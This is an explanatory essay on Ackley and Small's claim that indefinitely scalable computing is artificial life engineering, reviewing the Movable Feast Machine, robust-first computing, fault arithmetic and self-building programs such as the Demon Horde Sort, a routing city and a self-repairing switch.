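# Ackley and Small's claim that indefinitely scalable computing is artificial life engineering

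## The 2014 paper and its argument

Artificial life, or alife, is the study and building of systems with properties of living things, such as growth, self-repair, reproduction and evolution. "Soft" alife uses software, while other branches use robots and other hardware, or chemicals in a laboratory. In most soft alife, researchers simulate something like a cell or an ecosystem on an ordinary computer, which they treat as just equipment.

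In *Indefinitely Scalable Computing = Artificial Life Engineering* (2014), David Ackley and Trent Small, both of the University of New Mexico, argued that designing computers that can grow without limit and engineering artificial life are one project. The paper was presented in New York on 31 July 2014 and appears on pages 606 to 613 of the proceedings of ALIFE 14, a conference on the synthesis and simulation of living systems. Ackley had earlier worked on neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and computer security. Small also wrote a paper on local routing which, according to the forum commenter DonHopkins, explains how cars in a self-building simulated city find their way to nearby buildings.

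On his university page, Ackley describes life as a "self-repairing, space-filling, programmable computing system", and infers that the principles and software of alife will be central to large computers of the future. Most soft alife models, however, sit in separate computational universes, so engineers cannot easily combine their parts and scientists cannot easily generalise across them. A common "virtual physics" would help with both problems, but alife researchers are far from agreeing on its essential properties. Ackley and Small asked them to consider one candidate, indefinite scalability, which is a more modest request than the paper's title suggests by equating indefinitely scalable computing with artificial life engineering.

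### The program around the paper

Ackley had been developing the idea for some time. In *Real artificial life* (2000), he reversed the usual purpose of alife by proposing to use what biologists know about living systems to understand and design computers. He recounted how computers gained internal defences and then lost them. The wartime Colossus machines needed none because they stood inside a top-secret compound. Time-sharing machines of the 1960s served many users at once, so their designers added accounts, passwords and privileged modes. The designers of the personal computer dropped all of these because they reasoned that a machine for one person had nobody to guard against, and viruses followed almost immediately. Ackley admitted that his project could fail, since the connection between life and computation might not run in both directions.

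From 2009 he worked on a concrete design, the Movable Feast Machine, which behaves like a very large grid of cells updating at random moments. A short paper with Daniel Cannon in 2011 introduced the principle of indefinite scalability to operating-systems researchers, who gave it their workshop's prize for "Most Outrageous Opinion". Three publications followed in 2013: a long description of the machine written with Cannon and Lance Williams, an article for the alife community called *Bespoke Physics for Living Technology* (2013), and an essay on why efficiency costs robustness. After the 2014 paper came *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015), written with Elena Ackley, which proposed an abstraction in the spirit of probabilistic cellular automata for dividing the work between hardware and software. (A cellular automaton is a grid of sites, each holding a state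 that changes by a local rule; in a probabilistic one, chance enters into the change.)

The clearest statement of the reasoning is a question-and-answer summary in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (Ackley, 2016) that draws on the 2014 paper and five others. Ackley separates three ideas there. Indefinite scalability concerns hardware and architecture. Robust-first computing is an approach to programming that puts the ability to survive faults ahead of efficiency. Best-effort computing describes the whole system, in which neither the hardware nor the software guarantees a correct result, but both keep working to improve it.

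### What indefinite scalability rules out

A computer design is indefinitely scalable if engineers can expand it to any size without fundamental re-engineering. Growth may stop because the owner runs out of money, land, power or cooling, but never because of a limit inside the design. High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine* quotes the 2011 wording, which has the same meaning and comes with an example. A program that sorts numbers in the memory of a 32-bit machine works up to some billions of numbers, after which the address space runs out and somebody has to rewrite the program.

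Taken strictly, the principle excludes much familiar engineering. It rules out fixed-width addresses, because a fixed number of digits can name only finitely many places. The internet as people normally use it therefore fails the test, even though its newer addressing scheme allows more than 10^38 addresses. Ackley does not accept that this is enough for practical purposes. He holds that the principle loses its clarity once practical sufficiency counts. He also argues that internal limits cause other problems, since a scheme of globally unique names needs somebody to issue the names, resolve them and guard against forgeries.

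Indefinite scalability also rules out a central clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the signal from a clock ticking a billion times a second cannot cross a building-sized machine within one tick. For the same reason, no link between distant parts can have a fixed delay, which excludes hierarchical and hypercube networks that depend on such links. There can also be no global reset and no moment when the whole machine boots, since Ackley pictures a machine so large that its owners use it long before they finish building it.

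This leaves a tiling of many small interchangeable computers, each connected to its neighbours. Ackley (2011) reached this design in lecture slides through a thought experiment about computers the size of buildings, then cities, then solar systems. He concluded that any architecture that could work at all of those sizes would have to be asynchronous, locally connected and robust.

### Why determinism does not scale

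Robustness is on that list because hardware determinism fails in a machine that grows indefinitely. Hardware determinism is the guarantee that hardware will execute logic without error or else halt, so that the same program and input give the same output. Programmers rely on it so completely that ordinary software has no way to handle a processor that adds wrongly. Ackley points out that the guarantee is never quite perfect, because each unit of hardware has some small chance of an undetected error. An engineer who knows the size of the computation in advance can make the units reliable enough for it. But if the machine keeps growing and running, the computation eventually exceeds what the engineer allowed for, and wrong results reach the software.

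An illustration with invented but generous numbers shows how this goes. Let p be the probability of an undetected error in one unit during one step, N the number of units and T the number of steps. The expected number of errors is then

expected errors = p × N × T

Suppose p is 10^-20 and each unit performs 10^9 steps a second. A single unit then makes an error about once in three thousand years. A million units produce 10^-5 errors a second, or about one every 28 hours. With a billion units, each as reliable as before, the interval falls to 100 seconds.

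The other half of the promise, halting when something goes wrong, also scales badly. If each unit detects one fault every ten years, a million units detect one about every five minutes, and a billion units detect about three a second. A machine that stopped entirely at each fault would hardly run. This part of the argument does not depend on unusual error rates, and it seems the stronger part in practice.

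### The argument in both directions

The argument for artificial life starts from unreliable hardware, since some tiles in a large enough tiling are always broken. No operator can stop and reload the whole machine, so code still running next to the damage has to repair a damaged program. When an entire tile fails, a program on it survives only if copies exist elsewhere. Copies also allow work to proceed in parallel. Builders keep adding blank tiles at the edge, and software has to move into them without a central manager to assign the space. In the 2016 summary, Ackley therefore expects programs to heal, reproduce, migrate and colonise new hardware, and expects programming to become more like agriculture or animal husbandry than like solving logic puzzles. In *Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment* (2019), Ackley argued that living systems never had deterministic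 hardware and that they manage variability at every level of their organisation.

The argument in the opposite direction starts from alife's separate simulated worlds. If alife researchers shared one virtual physics, one group's membrane could enclose another group's replicator, and findings about both would hold in the same world. Indefinite scalability considerably narrows the choice of physics. It excludes evolutionary algorithms that rank the entire population once per generation, because the ranking requires global communication. It also excludes the usual cellular automaton, in which every site updates without error and in sync. Ackley classes deterministic cellular automata as only finitely scalable, though he thinks some probabilistic ones could be indefinitely scalable.

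The argument is stronger in the first direction than in the second. An engineer who accepts the premises about size and failure has to do something about repair, but the researcher is free to decline the second argument. A shared physics would need some rules, and one advantage of these is that somebody could build the result. But the wish for interoperability is not by itself a reason to require unlimited size, since a well-documented simulator with a fixed maximum grid would also let groups exchange parts. Indefinite scalability adds a reason for the shared world to resemble the physical one in being local, noisy and without a centre.

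### The security argument

Ackley also criticizes deterministic machines for reasons that apply even to small ones. Because programmers expect the hardware to be perfect, they remove redundancy to gain speed, which makes the software fragile. Because identical inputs give identical outputs, an attacker can rehearse an attack on one machine and expect it to work on the next. Ackley compares the effect of best-effort computing to that of sanitation on public health, and does not claim that it would eliminate attacks.

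Ackley's earlier work supports the point about predictability. From the 1990s, he, Stephanie Forrest and others argued for deliberately varying programs from one computer to another, and one such measure, randomising where a program's parts lie in memory, is now common. But engineers added this randomness to conventional machines, which weakens the case for abandoning determinism. The complaint about fragility is harder to answer by adding a feature like this.

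Software that copies itself into any free hardware also poses a risk, because it behaves like a virus. In a 2000 paper, Ackley gave the Melissa virus as an example of artificial life that already existed. Melissa was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999. He observed that the insides of cells and computers both suit viruses very well. A machine full of migrating, reproducing programs would need defences, and it is not obvious that they would be easier to design than today's.

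### Can error correction keep pace?

An engineer might accept the failure arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, arguing that redundancy can suppress errors faster than size produces them. Suppose three units in the billion-unit machine perform every step and a majority vote decides the result. If failures are independent and the voting never errs, a wrong result requires two units to fail on the same step, and its probability drops from p to about 3p², or 3 × 10^-40. The expected wait for an error rises from 100 seconds to roughly a hundred trillion years, so tripling the hardware removes the problem for any machine that anyone will build.

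Real voting circuits err, and failures often share a cause, such as heat or a bad power supply, so the true gain is smaller. Ackley can also answer that a hundred trillion years is still finite, and that being sufficient in practice does not count. That reply is consistent, but when errors are rare and undetected, the argument against determinism depends heavily on the strictness of the principle.

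In the 1950s John von Neumann studied how to build reliable automata from unreliable parts. He showed that enough redundancy can limit errors even when the components that correct them are also faulty. The redundancy has to grow with the size of the computation, though slowly. Engineers would therefore have to add redundancy to every unit whenever the machine grew, and indefinite scalability rules out this kind of re-engineering. Peter Gács later avoided the problem by constructing cellular automata in which every cell has a small constant chance of error at each step, yet the grid as a whole computes reliably. A longer or larger computation needs only more cells of the same kind, following the same rule.

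Ackley is right that noisy hardware of fixed design cannot guarantee determinism at every size, but it does not follow that all software must tolerate errors. Gács's result implies that, in principle, one error-correcting layer, designed once, could sit between the noisy cells and everything above them, so programmers could keep writing programs that assume perfect logic. They would still have to do without a global clock and a central memory, because of the speed of light rather than noise.

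It is less clear whether such a layer would be worth having. Gács's constructions are extremely elaborate, and they assume small, scattered, temporary errors, whereas tiles in a real machine fail permanently. Ackley stresses that conventional hardware already uses a lot of resources to be reliable, such as a whole wire to carry a single bit. He would rather spread redundancy through all levels of the software, because a program designed for a specific computation can sometimes tolerate an error that a general-purpose layer would do extra work to correct.

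Current practice lies between these positions. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, report that hardware faults occur as often as daily in some large systems, and that operators typically handle them with checkpoints, saving the state of the computation at intervals and returning to the last saved state after a fault. For some flagship workloads this takes on the order of 100 petabytes of fast disk. When the whole machine is checkpointed, the computation stops advancing once faults arrive faster than the machine can save and restore its state. Restoring only the damaged region, which is already a kind of self-repair, avoids that limit.

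Detecting errors, by contrast, adds little overhead. Moreno and colleagues list parity bits, checksums and repeated operations among the methods, and they therefore treat corrupted data as missing data. Software that can handle missing data then needs no separate way to handle corrupted data. This approach departs much less from determinism than the one Ackley recommends, and it removes a large share of the undetected errors on which his in-principle argument depends.

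### Does needing self-repair amount to needing life?

Even if very large machines need software that repairs, copies and moves itself, whether that makes them artificial life depends on how "life" is defined. Storage systems rebuild the contents of a failed disk from the surviving ones, and network protocols resend lost packets, but nobody calls them alive. In his 2000 paper, Ackley used the word very broadly, suggesting that a "living" system may simply be one that runs an effective procedure with no intended end. That would include operating systems, and it makes the claim that indefinitely scalable computing is artificial life engineering nearly true by definition and therefore uninformative.

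*Open Problems in Artificial Life*, a list of the field's grand challenges that Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues drew up after a conference in 2000, sets a higher standard. It describes molecular life as a self-reproducing organisation that constructs itself in a simple environment and can evolve. Repair and copying cover part of this description, but not evolution. An engineer may have good reason to keep evolution out, because in most applications it is a fault if a program's copies drift away from the original. For digital organisms, Bedau and colleagues also require that the internal organisation and boundaries arise from the activity of lower-level primitives and be sustained by it. A structure that a programmer has designed in detail may be sustained in this way, by continually rebuilding itself, but it did not arise in this way.

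Ackley's own account of his purpose fits the weaker reading. In *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, written for the Computing Research Association, he explains that best-effort software uses reproduction, growth and healing as engineering tools, not as a model of any natural creature. On this reading, the 2014 paper's title means that builders of indefinitely scalable computers and builders of artificial life need many of the same techniques. That claim is substantial and plausible, but it does not make the two fields identical, since each also has needs that the other lacks.

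### Science before engineering

The word "engineering" in the title is open to dispute. Bedau and colleagues state that alife is "foremost a scientific rather than an engineering endeavor", because people still understand so little about how living systems emerge and evolve. They list fourteen problems, putting understanding before applications. An unlimited computer would not help with several of them, such as making a molecular proto-organism in the laboratory or establishing ethical principles. They estimate that simulating a single cell from its molecules upward would take at least 10^15 times the computation of the large simulations of that time, which is still a finite amount.

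Scale does matter for some of the science. One of the problems is to determine what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing novelty or complexity, and a world of fixed size may cut it short. Moreno and colleagues cite an estimate that the biosphere holds 5 × 10^30 living cells, which can store and process at least as much information as 10^20 supercomputers of about 2015. They also cite evidence that a lack of computing power has held back experiments on how evolution keeps producing complexity. So a scientist could want what Ackley and Small want to build, though for different reasons and without needing its size to be unlimited in principle.

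The drawbacks of best-effort computing fall mainly on the scientist. An experimenter with a deterministic computer can rerun an evolutionary history exactly, change a single mutation and watch what follows. Best-effort computing does not guarantee identical repetition, and Moreno and colleagues warn that it can also bias results in ways that are hard to see. For instance, when candidate programs finish their evaluations at different times, selection can favour the ones that run quickly. Evolution is so sensitive to single events that partial repeatability is of little use for studying the fate of one particular lineage.

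The same authors still think that digital evolution suits this kind of computing unusually well. Replicators refill the space that a fault has emptied, and selection removes damaged copies. A biologist who studies life as it could be in abstract worlds is also freer to accept odd physics than an engineer who simulates a particular bridge. They compromise by deciding case by case which parts of an experiment may be unreliable. An error in the simulated population spreads into everything that happens later, while an error in recording the population affects only the analysis, so it is often safer to allow errors in the recording. Ackley and Small's proposal concerns the physics of the simulated world, where errors matter more.

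### How others have taken up the framing

Alife researchers still cite the paper, for example in the 2019 editorial *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* and in *Microcosmos* (2026), a paper on alife for graphics processors. Such citations show that researchers know the idea, but they are little evidence of whether researchers accept the equation in the title.

The views of people who build large evolution experiments are more telling. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) divides scaling up artificial life into distributing the work well across the available hardware and shaping the simulated world's rules to suit that hardware. It presents Ackley's work as a strong combination of both, and notes that he went further than others by also designing the hardware. Moreno and colleagues cite the 2014 paper when they credit Ackley with leading a "particularly ambitious,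 and outspoken" exploration of computing beyond determinism.

Moreno and colleagues disagree with Ackley about which hardware to use. Ackley's work has aimed at specially made experimental hardware, but the most powerful computers available to researchers are built to meet the demands of a mass market, currently the market for AI. Moreno and colleagues therefore make adapting to those computers the priority, a position that *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) had already taken about existing parallel systems in general. They keep indefinite scalability as a long-term aim but drop the demand that researchers begin with a design that has no internal limit.

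## The Movable Feast Machine and its sorting program

Ackley and Cannon proposed the Movable Feast Machine (MFM) in *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability* (2011). Each tile in the MFM is a small conventional computer with its own processor and memory. Every tile runs the same control program, which treats part of the tile's memory as a patch of a two-dimensional grid. A grid site is either empty or holds an atom, a short string of bits. Some of the bits identify the atom's element, the type that determines its behavior, much as a class does for objects in an ordinary programming language. Programs consist of atoms, and since atoms can move, a program has no permanent address.

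Williams's *Robust Evaluation of Expressions by Distributed Virtual Machines* describes the 2012 version, in which an atom has 64 bits. Sixteen form a header, which leaves 48 for the programmer. One update can read and change every site within four horizontal or vertical steps of a central site. These 41 sites form a diamond called the event window, which holds 41 × 64 = 2,624 bits. Each tile has 48 × 48 sites. High Scalability quotes Ackley and Cannon's answer to programmers who might find the atom or the window too small: "You might well be right. Let's find out."

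### One event, step by step

All change on the grid comes from events, each of which updates one event window. In Ackley's design, every tile repeats the same cycle:

1. The tile picks one of its own sites at random.
2. If the window around that site includes anything that a neighbouring tile also keeps a copy of, the tile has to obtain a lock from that neighbour. The neighbour may be trying to lock the same area for an event of its own.
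3. The tile finds the element of the atom at the centre and runs that element's code on the window.
4. It writes the changed atoms to its patch of the grid.
5. It passes the changes on to any neighbours that keep copies of those sites.

Each tile caches the strip of its neighbours' sites that its own windows can reach, because a window near the edge of a tile covers sites on the next tile. With the 2012 sizes, this strip is four sites deep, so an event centred within eight sites of the edge can affect a neighbour's cache. A tile with neighbours on all sides therefore has a core of 32 × 32 sites, or 44% of the tile, where events need no lock. Elsewhere on the machine, events can run at the same time as long as their windows do not overlap. Ackley writes that tiles "seek" consistent caches, which is weaker than a guarantee that the copies agree.

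### Why events can be deterministic

Programming a single event is fairly conventional. The element's code is an ordinary serial function, and no other event changes the window while it runs, so the same window and random inputs give the same result. The machine as a whole is unpredictable because tiles choose sites at random and compete for locks, and because hardware sometimes fails. Two runs from the same starting grid soon diverge, since their events happen in different places and in a different order.

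An event needs flawless execution for only a very short time, whereas a conventional program may need it for months. In his summer school slides, *Robustness in computer science*, Ackley (2011) quotes John von Neumann's 1948 prediction that a future logic of automata would have to consider the length of its chains of operations. When an event goes wrong, the immediate damage should stay within 41 sites, provided that the faulty processor does not write elsewhere in the tile's memory, where the rest of the patch is stored. Later events can still spread the damage. The tradeoff is that event code cannot keep data outside the window or assume that data it left in the window will still be there next time.

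By contrast, each cell in Conway's Game of Life, the best-known ordinary cellular automaton, holds one bit and changes only itself, based on its own state and its eight neighbours' states. All cells update together. A table of 2^9 = 512 entries covers every case. Such a table for an MFM window would need 2^2,624 entries, so the MFM runs code instead. Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013), in *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, compare the design to an object-oriented asynchronous cellular automaton.

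Another difference, DonHopkins points out, is that an MFM event can write to its whole window, which makes movement much easier. In an ordinary cellular automaton, an object moves only if one cell erases it while another creates it, and if the cells update at different times, the object can vanish or be duplicated. A single MFM event can erase the object from its old position and create it in the new one.

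### The Fork Bomb

Programmers write elements in ulam, a language designed to look familiar to anyone used to object-oriented programming. The ulam compiler produces C++, which a standard compiler then turns into machine code. Ackley's smallest complete example is the Fork Bomb, named after a kind of program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer clogs up. Its behaviour takes one line:

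```
ew[1] = ew[0];
```

Here `ew` is the event window, `ew[0]` is its centre and `ew[1]` is a site next to the centre. The line copies the central atom into the adjacent site, replacing whatever was there. A separate declaration makes the machine turn or flip the window at random for each event, so the copy can go north, south, east or west.

Suppose a grid of twelve sites holds one Fork Bomb (F) and one atom of data (D). Three events centred on Fork Bombs might go like this:

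```
start       event 1     event 2     event 3
. . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. F . D     . F F D     . F F F     . F F F
. . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . F . .
```

In the first event, the bomb copies itself to the east. In the second, the new copy also copies itself to the east, erasing the data there. In the third, the original bomb copies itself again, this time to the south. If the middle bomb copied itself to the west in the next event, nothing would change, because it would overwrite another bomb. Once a cluster forms, most of its bombs only overwrite other bombs, so the population grows only at the edge. The edge advances at a roughly steady speed, so the number of bombs grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time.

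The example also shows that the grid itself does little to protect data. Any atom can overwrite any other atom in its window, so a program has to use other atoms to keep its data intact.

The machine has no global clock, so Ackley measures elapsed time in average events per site (AEPS), the total number of events divided by the number of sites. When event sites are chosen at random on a large grid, about 37% of sites have had no event after 1 AEPS, while some have had several. Converting AEPS to seconds requires the average event rate, which the 2011 slides define as a tile's events per second divided by its number of sites. A tile of 2,304 sites that performed 230,400 events a second would have a rate of 100 and would take ten seconds to complete 1,000 AEPS.

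### The Demon Horde Sort

The Demon Horde Sort, one of the earliest programs for the MFM, puts a continuous stream of numbers into rough order. Its name alludes to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in physics that separates fast molecules from slow ones. Emitters on the east side of a channel place data atoms on the grid, each holding a random 32-bit number. Atoms called sorters carry the data westward, and absorbers on the west side remove it. Small numbers are supposed to leave at the north end of the west side and large ones at the south end, so the position where a number leaves indicates its place in the order.

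Each sorter stores the value of the last number it moved. When it meets another number, it compares the two and tries to move the new one west, and also north if it is smaller or south if it is larger. Carrying this value lets the sorter compare data atoms that are too far apart to interact.

Take a sorter that has 50 in store and meets 20, 70, 60 and 30 in turn:

| Number met | Number in store | Direction of move |
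|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | west and north |
| 70 | 20 | west and south |
| 60 | 70 | west and north |
| 30 | 60 | west and north |

The 60 is the second largest of the four, but it has gone the wrong way because it happened to follow the 70. If a second sorter further west has just moved the 30 when it meets the 60, it sends the 60 back south. A number's final position depends on many such comparisons.

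A simplified model shows why this works. Let q be the fraction of all numbers that are smaller than a given number, and suppose each sorter's stored value is an independent random draw. The number then moves south with probability q and north with probability 1 − q. If every move shifts it by one row, then after k moves

average shift south = k(2q − 1) rows

standard deviation = 2√(kq(1 − q)) rows

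For q = 0.6 and ten moves, the average shift is 2 rows and the standard deviation about 3, so the number could easily be on the wrong side. After a hundred moves, the shift is 20 rows and the standard deviation about 10. This estimate ignores the channel's walls and the way sorters in the south come to store mostly large numbers, which makes their comparisons finer. But it agrees with Ackley's observation that sorting quality generally improves as the channel gets longer relative to its width. The width limits the resolution, because numbers can leave a 40-row channel in at most 40 different positions.

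Faults in the sorters do little harm. If an error corrupts a sorter's stored value, the sorter may misdirect one number, but it then replaces the bad value with the next one. An error in a data atom is worse, because the sorters will place the number according to its corrupted value, and nothing in the scheme can restore the original.

Sorters also disappear, so the program has to maintain their numbers. It does this with two types of atom, the Dynamic Regulator (DReg) and Res, the raw material for sorters. Ackley's slides give the odds for a simple version in which Res is called Stem. At each event, a DReg looks at one random neighbouring site. If the site is empty, the DReg creates another DReg there with a chance of 1 in 1,000, or failing that a Stem with a chance of 1 in 200. If the site is occupied, the DReg erases another DReg with a chance of 1 in 10 and anything else with a chance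 of 1 in 100. The DReg then moves at random.

With these odds, a well-mixed grid settles at one DReg for every 100 empty sites, the point where creation balances erasure. The same balance gives one Stem for every two empty sites. The grid is then about 66% empty, 33% Stem and 0.7% DReg. If a fault wipes out half the Stems, creation outpaces erasure until they recover.

At this density a Stem survives for about 15,000 AEPS on average, while a sorter has an event about once per AEPS. This difference is why Ackley says that a programmer can basically ignore the regulator except when considering long-term behaviour. But if the sorting program used the same rule unchanged, the regulator would occasionally erase a number too.

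### Does it matter that the output is wrong?

The Demon Horde Sort does not sort correctly. Ackley accepts this obvious objection but replies that correctness is not an option for this problem. The emitters produce numbers intermittently and unpredictably, so the largest number at a given moment is not even well defined. This is a fair reply for a stream that never ends, where any ranking is provisional because a larger number may arrive next.

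It does not cover a fixed list, such as a company's payroll, which has exactly one correct order apart from ties. It also does not cover every task on a stream. For example, whether a message has reached the right address does not depend on what arrives later. Even in the sorter's own task, there is a definite answer to whether every number that enters also leaves, exactly once and with its value unchanged.

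The MFM can also run computations with one right answer. Williams compiled arithmetic expressions into instructions and represented each instruction as a pair of linked atoms wandering over the grid. An instruction passes the state of the computation to the next one when the two come close enough. Programs in the language cannot change existing values, so any number of copies of an instruction can coexist without contradicting each other.

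Copying individual instructions requires much less redundancy than copying whole programs. Williams considers a program of 256 instructions, each with a 1% chance of failure. For a 99% chance that at least one complete copy succeeds, an engineer needs 59 copies of the program. If the program can use any surviving copy of each instruction, three copies of each are enough.

Simulations partly confirmed the advantage. The program computed (1 + 2) × 3, and partway through each run Williams removed a large part of the grid. With 16 copies of everything, the program still finished 90% of the time after losing 70% of the grid. It handled continual failures less well. Above 64 failures per million updates, extra copies made no difference. The remaining atoms were so sparse that they seldom met, which slowed the computation and exposed it to more failures before it could finish. The simulated failures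 only removed atoms, so the experiment did not test whether the program tolerates atoms with corrupted contents.

### The price of robustness

The Demon Horde Sort makes many more comparisons than a conventional sorting program. In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) argues that such apparent waste can be useful. His example is bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps adjacent items that are out of order. It would take years to sort a billion items, while quick sort took under ten minutes on his laptop.

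Ackley ran each of bubble sort, quick sort and merge sort on 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards, using a comparison routine that gave a random answer 10% of the time. He measured error as the sum of the cards' distances from their proper positions, which can be at most 1,352. Bubble sort made the smallest errors. It compares cards repeatedly, which repairs many mistakes, and moves them only one place at a time, which limits the damage from the rest. The Demon Horde Sort has both features.

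The other two algorithms became competitive with bubble sort when Ackley repeated each comparison six times and took the most common answer. He called this a "cheap hack", but the result weakens the case for bubble sort. Merge sort needs roughly 230 comparisons to sort 52 cards, or about 1,400 when each is repeated six times. Bubble sort makes between 1,300 and 2,600, depending on how it is written. When errors are independent, the two algorithms therefore seem to achieve similar robustness with a similar number of comparisons.

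Bubble sort's advantage is clearer when errors are not independent. Ackley also tried a comparison routine that repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Even with six repeats, quick sort and merge sort both had errors above 250. Real faults often come in bursts, so this test is probably more relevant.

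A slow algorithm is not necessarily robust, however. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) sorted random numbers, adding noise to both values in each comparison, so mistakes were most likely between close values. With 50 numbers and 10% noise, merge sort was both faster and more accurate than selection sort and insertion sort. In insertion sort, one wrong comparison can affect the position of all the other items. The most accurate method was a round robin, which compares every pair once and ranks the numbers by their wins, so mistakes tend to cancel out.

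Elmenreich and colleagues also cite algorithms that sort perfectly despite faulty comparisons, provided the total number of errors stays below a known limit. Assuming such a limit is reasonable when sorting a payroll, but it is harder to justify on a machine that keeps growing, because the number of errors grows too.

An algorithm's apparent robustness also depends on how one measures error. Jones and Ackley (2014), in *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, assessed each comparison by the expected damage if it failed, and found that different plausible measures of error could change which comparisons mattered most. For example, one user may care how far items are from their correct places, while another may care only whether the top item is right.

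In his later dissertation under Ackley, *Criticality Assessments for Improving Algorithmic Robustness* (2018), Jones found that efficient sorting algorithms are less robust at large scale than inefficient ones. He also showed that errors can be reduced without extra work. By shifting failures in two matrix multiplication methods to places where they did less harm, he cut the output error by 38% to 63% with almost the same number of failures.

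## Programs that build, repair and copy themselves

The sorters in the Demon Horde Sort have no fixed arrangement, so the program works as long as there are enough of them. Many other programs need particular parts in particular places, and on the MFM they have to build that layout themselves and rebuild it after damage. The argument for artificial life also requires programs that move and copy themselves. Researchers have demonstrated all of these abilities in simulation, though mostly in separate programs. People designed all of these programs, and none of them evolved.

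Ackley presents the 2014 paper on his university page beside a picture captioned "Engineered agents construct a large structure". The picture is evidence of growth, but it does not show whether the agents could repair the structure or how often they succeed in building it. More detail is available for later projects.

### A city with road signs

The self-building city is separate work that cites the 2014 paper. Small, in *Local Routing in a new Indefinitely Scalable Architecture*, wanted to send data across the MFM without addresses. The data travel as cars, each with at least 59 bits to spare for a message, and the whole city grows from one street atom:

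1. The street copies itself in a straight line. Sometimes it makes an intersection instead, and new streets branch off from there.
2. Streets lay sidewalk atoms along both sides.
3. After a set number of events, a sidewalk atom creates a building on the side away from the street. The building spreads along the sidewalk up to a maximum size.
4. Buildings put cars on the street. A car has a destination and a limited supply of fuel, and it disappears when it arrives or runs out.

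A street overwrites anything in its path except cars, intersections and other streets, so the city takes over space easily but can destroy other programs nearby. Small suggests attaching the city to the Demon Horde Sort to carry sorted numbers away, but under these rules the streets would overwrite the sorter.

A car cannot look for one particular building, because the MFM has no global addresses. Small instead gives each building one of 24 types, and a car can stop at any building of the right type. Ackley similarly thinks the internet could become indefinitely scalable by relying heavily on anycasting, which delivers a request to any one of several machines that offer the same service. The network could then grow without limit, but the number of kinds of request would have to stay finite.

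Each sidewalk atom serves as a road sign by storing its distance, in city blocks, from the nearest building of each type. For example, a sidewalk atom next to a school records 0 for schools. The other sidewalk atoms on that block copy the lowest number among their neighbours, so they soon record 0 too. An atom across the street adds one and records 1, and the number rises by one with each further street. When a car reaches an intersection, the intersection reads the surrounding signs and sends the car towards the lowest number for its destination.

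The signs can express only distances from 0 to 3, because they have two bits for each of 24 types. In the version of the MFM that Small used, an atom has 71 free bits, and three bits for each type would take 72.

Small compared three ways of choosing a direction at intersections, with ten runs of each and a newly grown city for every run:

| Method | Cars that arrived | Average events to arrive |
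|---|---|---|
| Random turns | 91% | 29.4 |
| Road signs | 98.2% | 20.05 |
| Road signs and remembered directions | 98.22% | 17.7 |

Random turns work surprisingly well because the city is dense, so a building of the right type is usually close. The signs cut the share of lost cars from 9% to under 2%. In the third method, each intersection also stores where it last sent a car of each type. This hardly changed the share of lost cars, but it shortened the average journey by another 12%, mainly by keeping cars out of dead ends. The averages cover only cars that arrived. Under random routing, many cars on the longest journeys probably ran out of fuel, so its real disadvantage is larger than the table shows.

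The network loses almost 2% of its data and needs a way to resend it. This is difficult because the receiver can send an acknowledgement only to a type of building, not to a particular sender.

Small expects traffic to resume after a short rebuilding stage in many kinds of disaster, and DonHopkins describes a video in which the city repairs itself. But Small took measurements only in undamaged cities, and the signs may not recover as well as the streets. As Small writes the rule, a number on a sign can fall but never rise. Suppose a disaster destroys the only school on a block and a building of another type replaces it. The surviving signs still show 0 for schools, and new signs copy the 0 from them. A fault that wrongly set one entry to 0 would spread in the same way. Cars would then circle the block until they ran out of fuel, even though the city looked fully repaired.

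### A data switch that rebuilds itself

The data switch that Ackley described in 2016 resembles standard network equipment. It has four ports and moves packets of data to the ports they are meant for. Each packet holds 32 bits of content and an 8-bit sequence number, though the switch does not put packets back in order.

The switch starts as a single wall atom. The outline of a box grows from this atom, followed by an insulating layer of passive walls with the four ports set into it, and then a grid of evenly spaced routing atoms inside. Routing atoms close to a port detect it directly. The others receive information about it through gossip, in which neighbouring atoms repeatedly exchange their records. For instance, if every atom records one more than the lowest distance among its neighbours, the numbers form a slope that packets can follow down to the port.

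Ackley ran the switch on four simulated tiles. After 1,000 AEPS it was complete but had a backlog of packets, and by 2,000 AEPS it was running smoothly. At 2,500 AEPS he reset three of the four tiles. The switch immediately began to reassemble itself and was almost fully repaired by 3,000 AEPS.

These times come from one illustrated run of what Ackley calls a "toy" switch. He reported no repeated runs and did not count how many packets the switch lost or delivered, before or after the damage. The run is good evidence that such recovery is possible, but gives little indication of how reliable the recovery is.

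The switch took at most 1,000 AEPS to build from one atom and about 500 to nearly rebuild from what remained on one tile. This suggests that repair here is just growth from a larger starting point. Ackley similarly describes robust-first computing as continuous self-construction, in contrast to the traditional practice of building something once and trusting it to stay intact.

Growth can restore the switch's layout but not the packets that were on the three tiles, because the fourth tile holds no record of them. If Ackley had reset the fourth tile too, no atom would have been left to grow from. A program could survive a reset of all its tiles only if it had moved away or had a copy elsewhere.

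### Digital cells

The city and the switch both stay where they grow. An object that fits inside the event window can move in a single event. A larger object has to move piece by piece, and the pieces may go in different directions. Information about a change spreads slowly, because one event can carry it at most eight sites, from one edge of the window to the other. In an object 40 sites wide, it needs at least five successive events to cross, and the machine picks event sites at random.

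In *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology*, Ackley (2018) addressed this problem with C211, a simplified digital cell. Its interior, or cytoplasm, is a loose collection of atoms with no fixed shape or density. These atoms use gossip to coordinate operations such as moving the cell. A membrane with two different layers encloses the cytoplasm, partly isolates it from its surroundings, and adjusts as it shifts.

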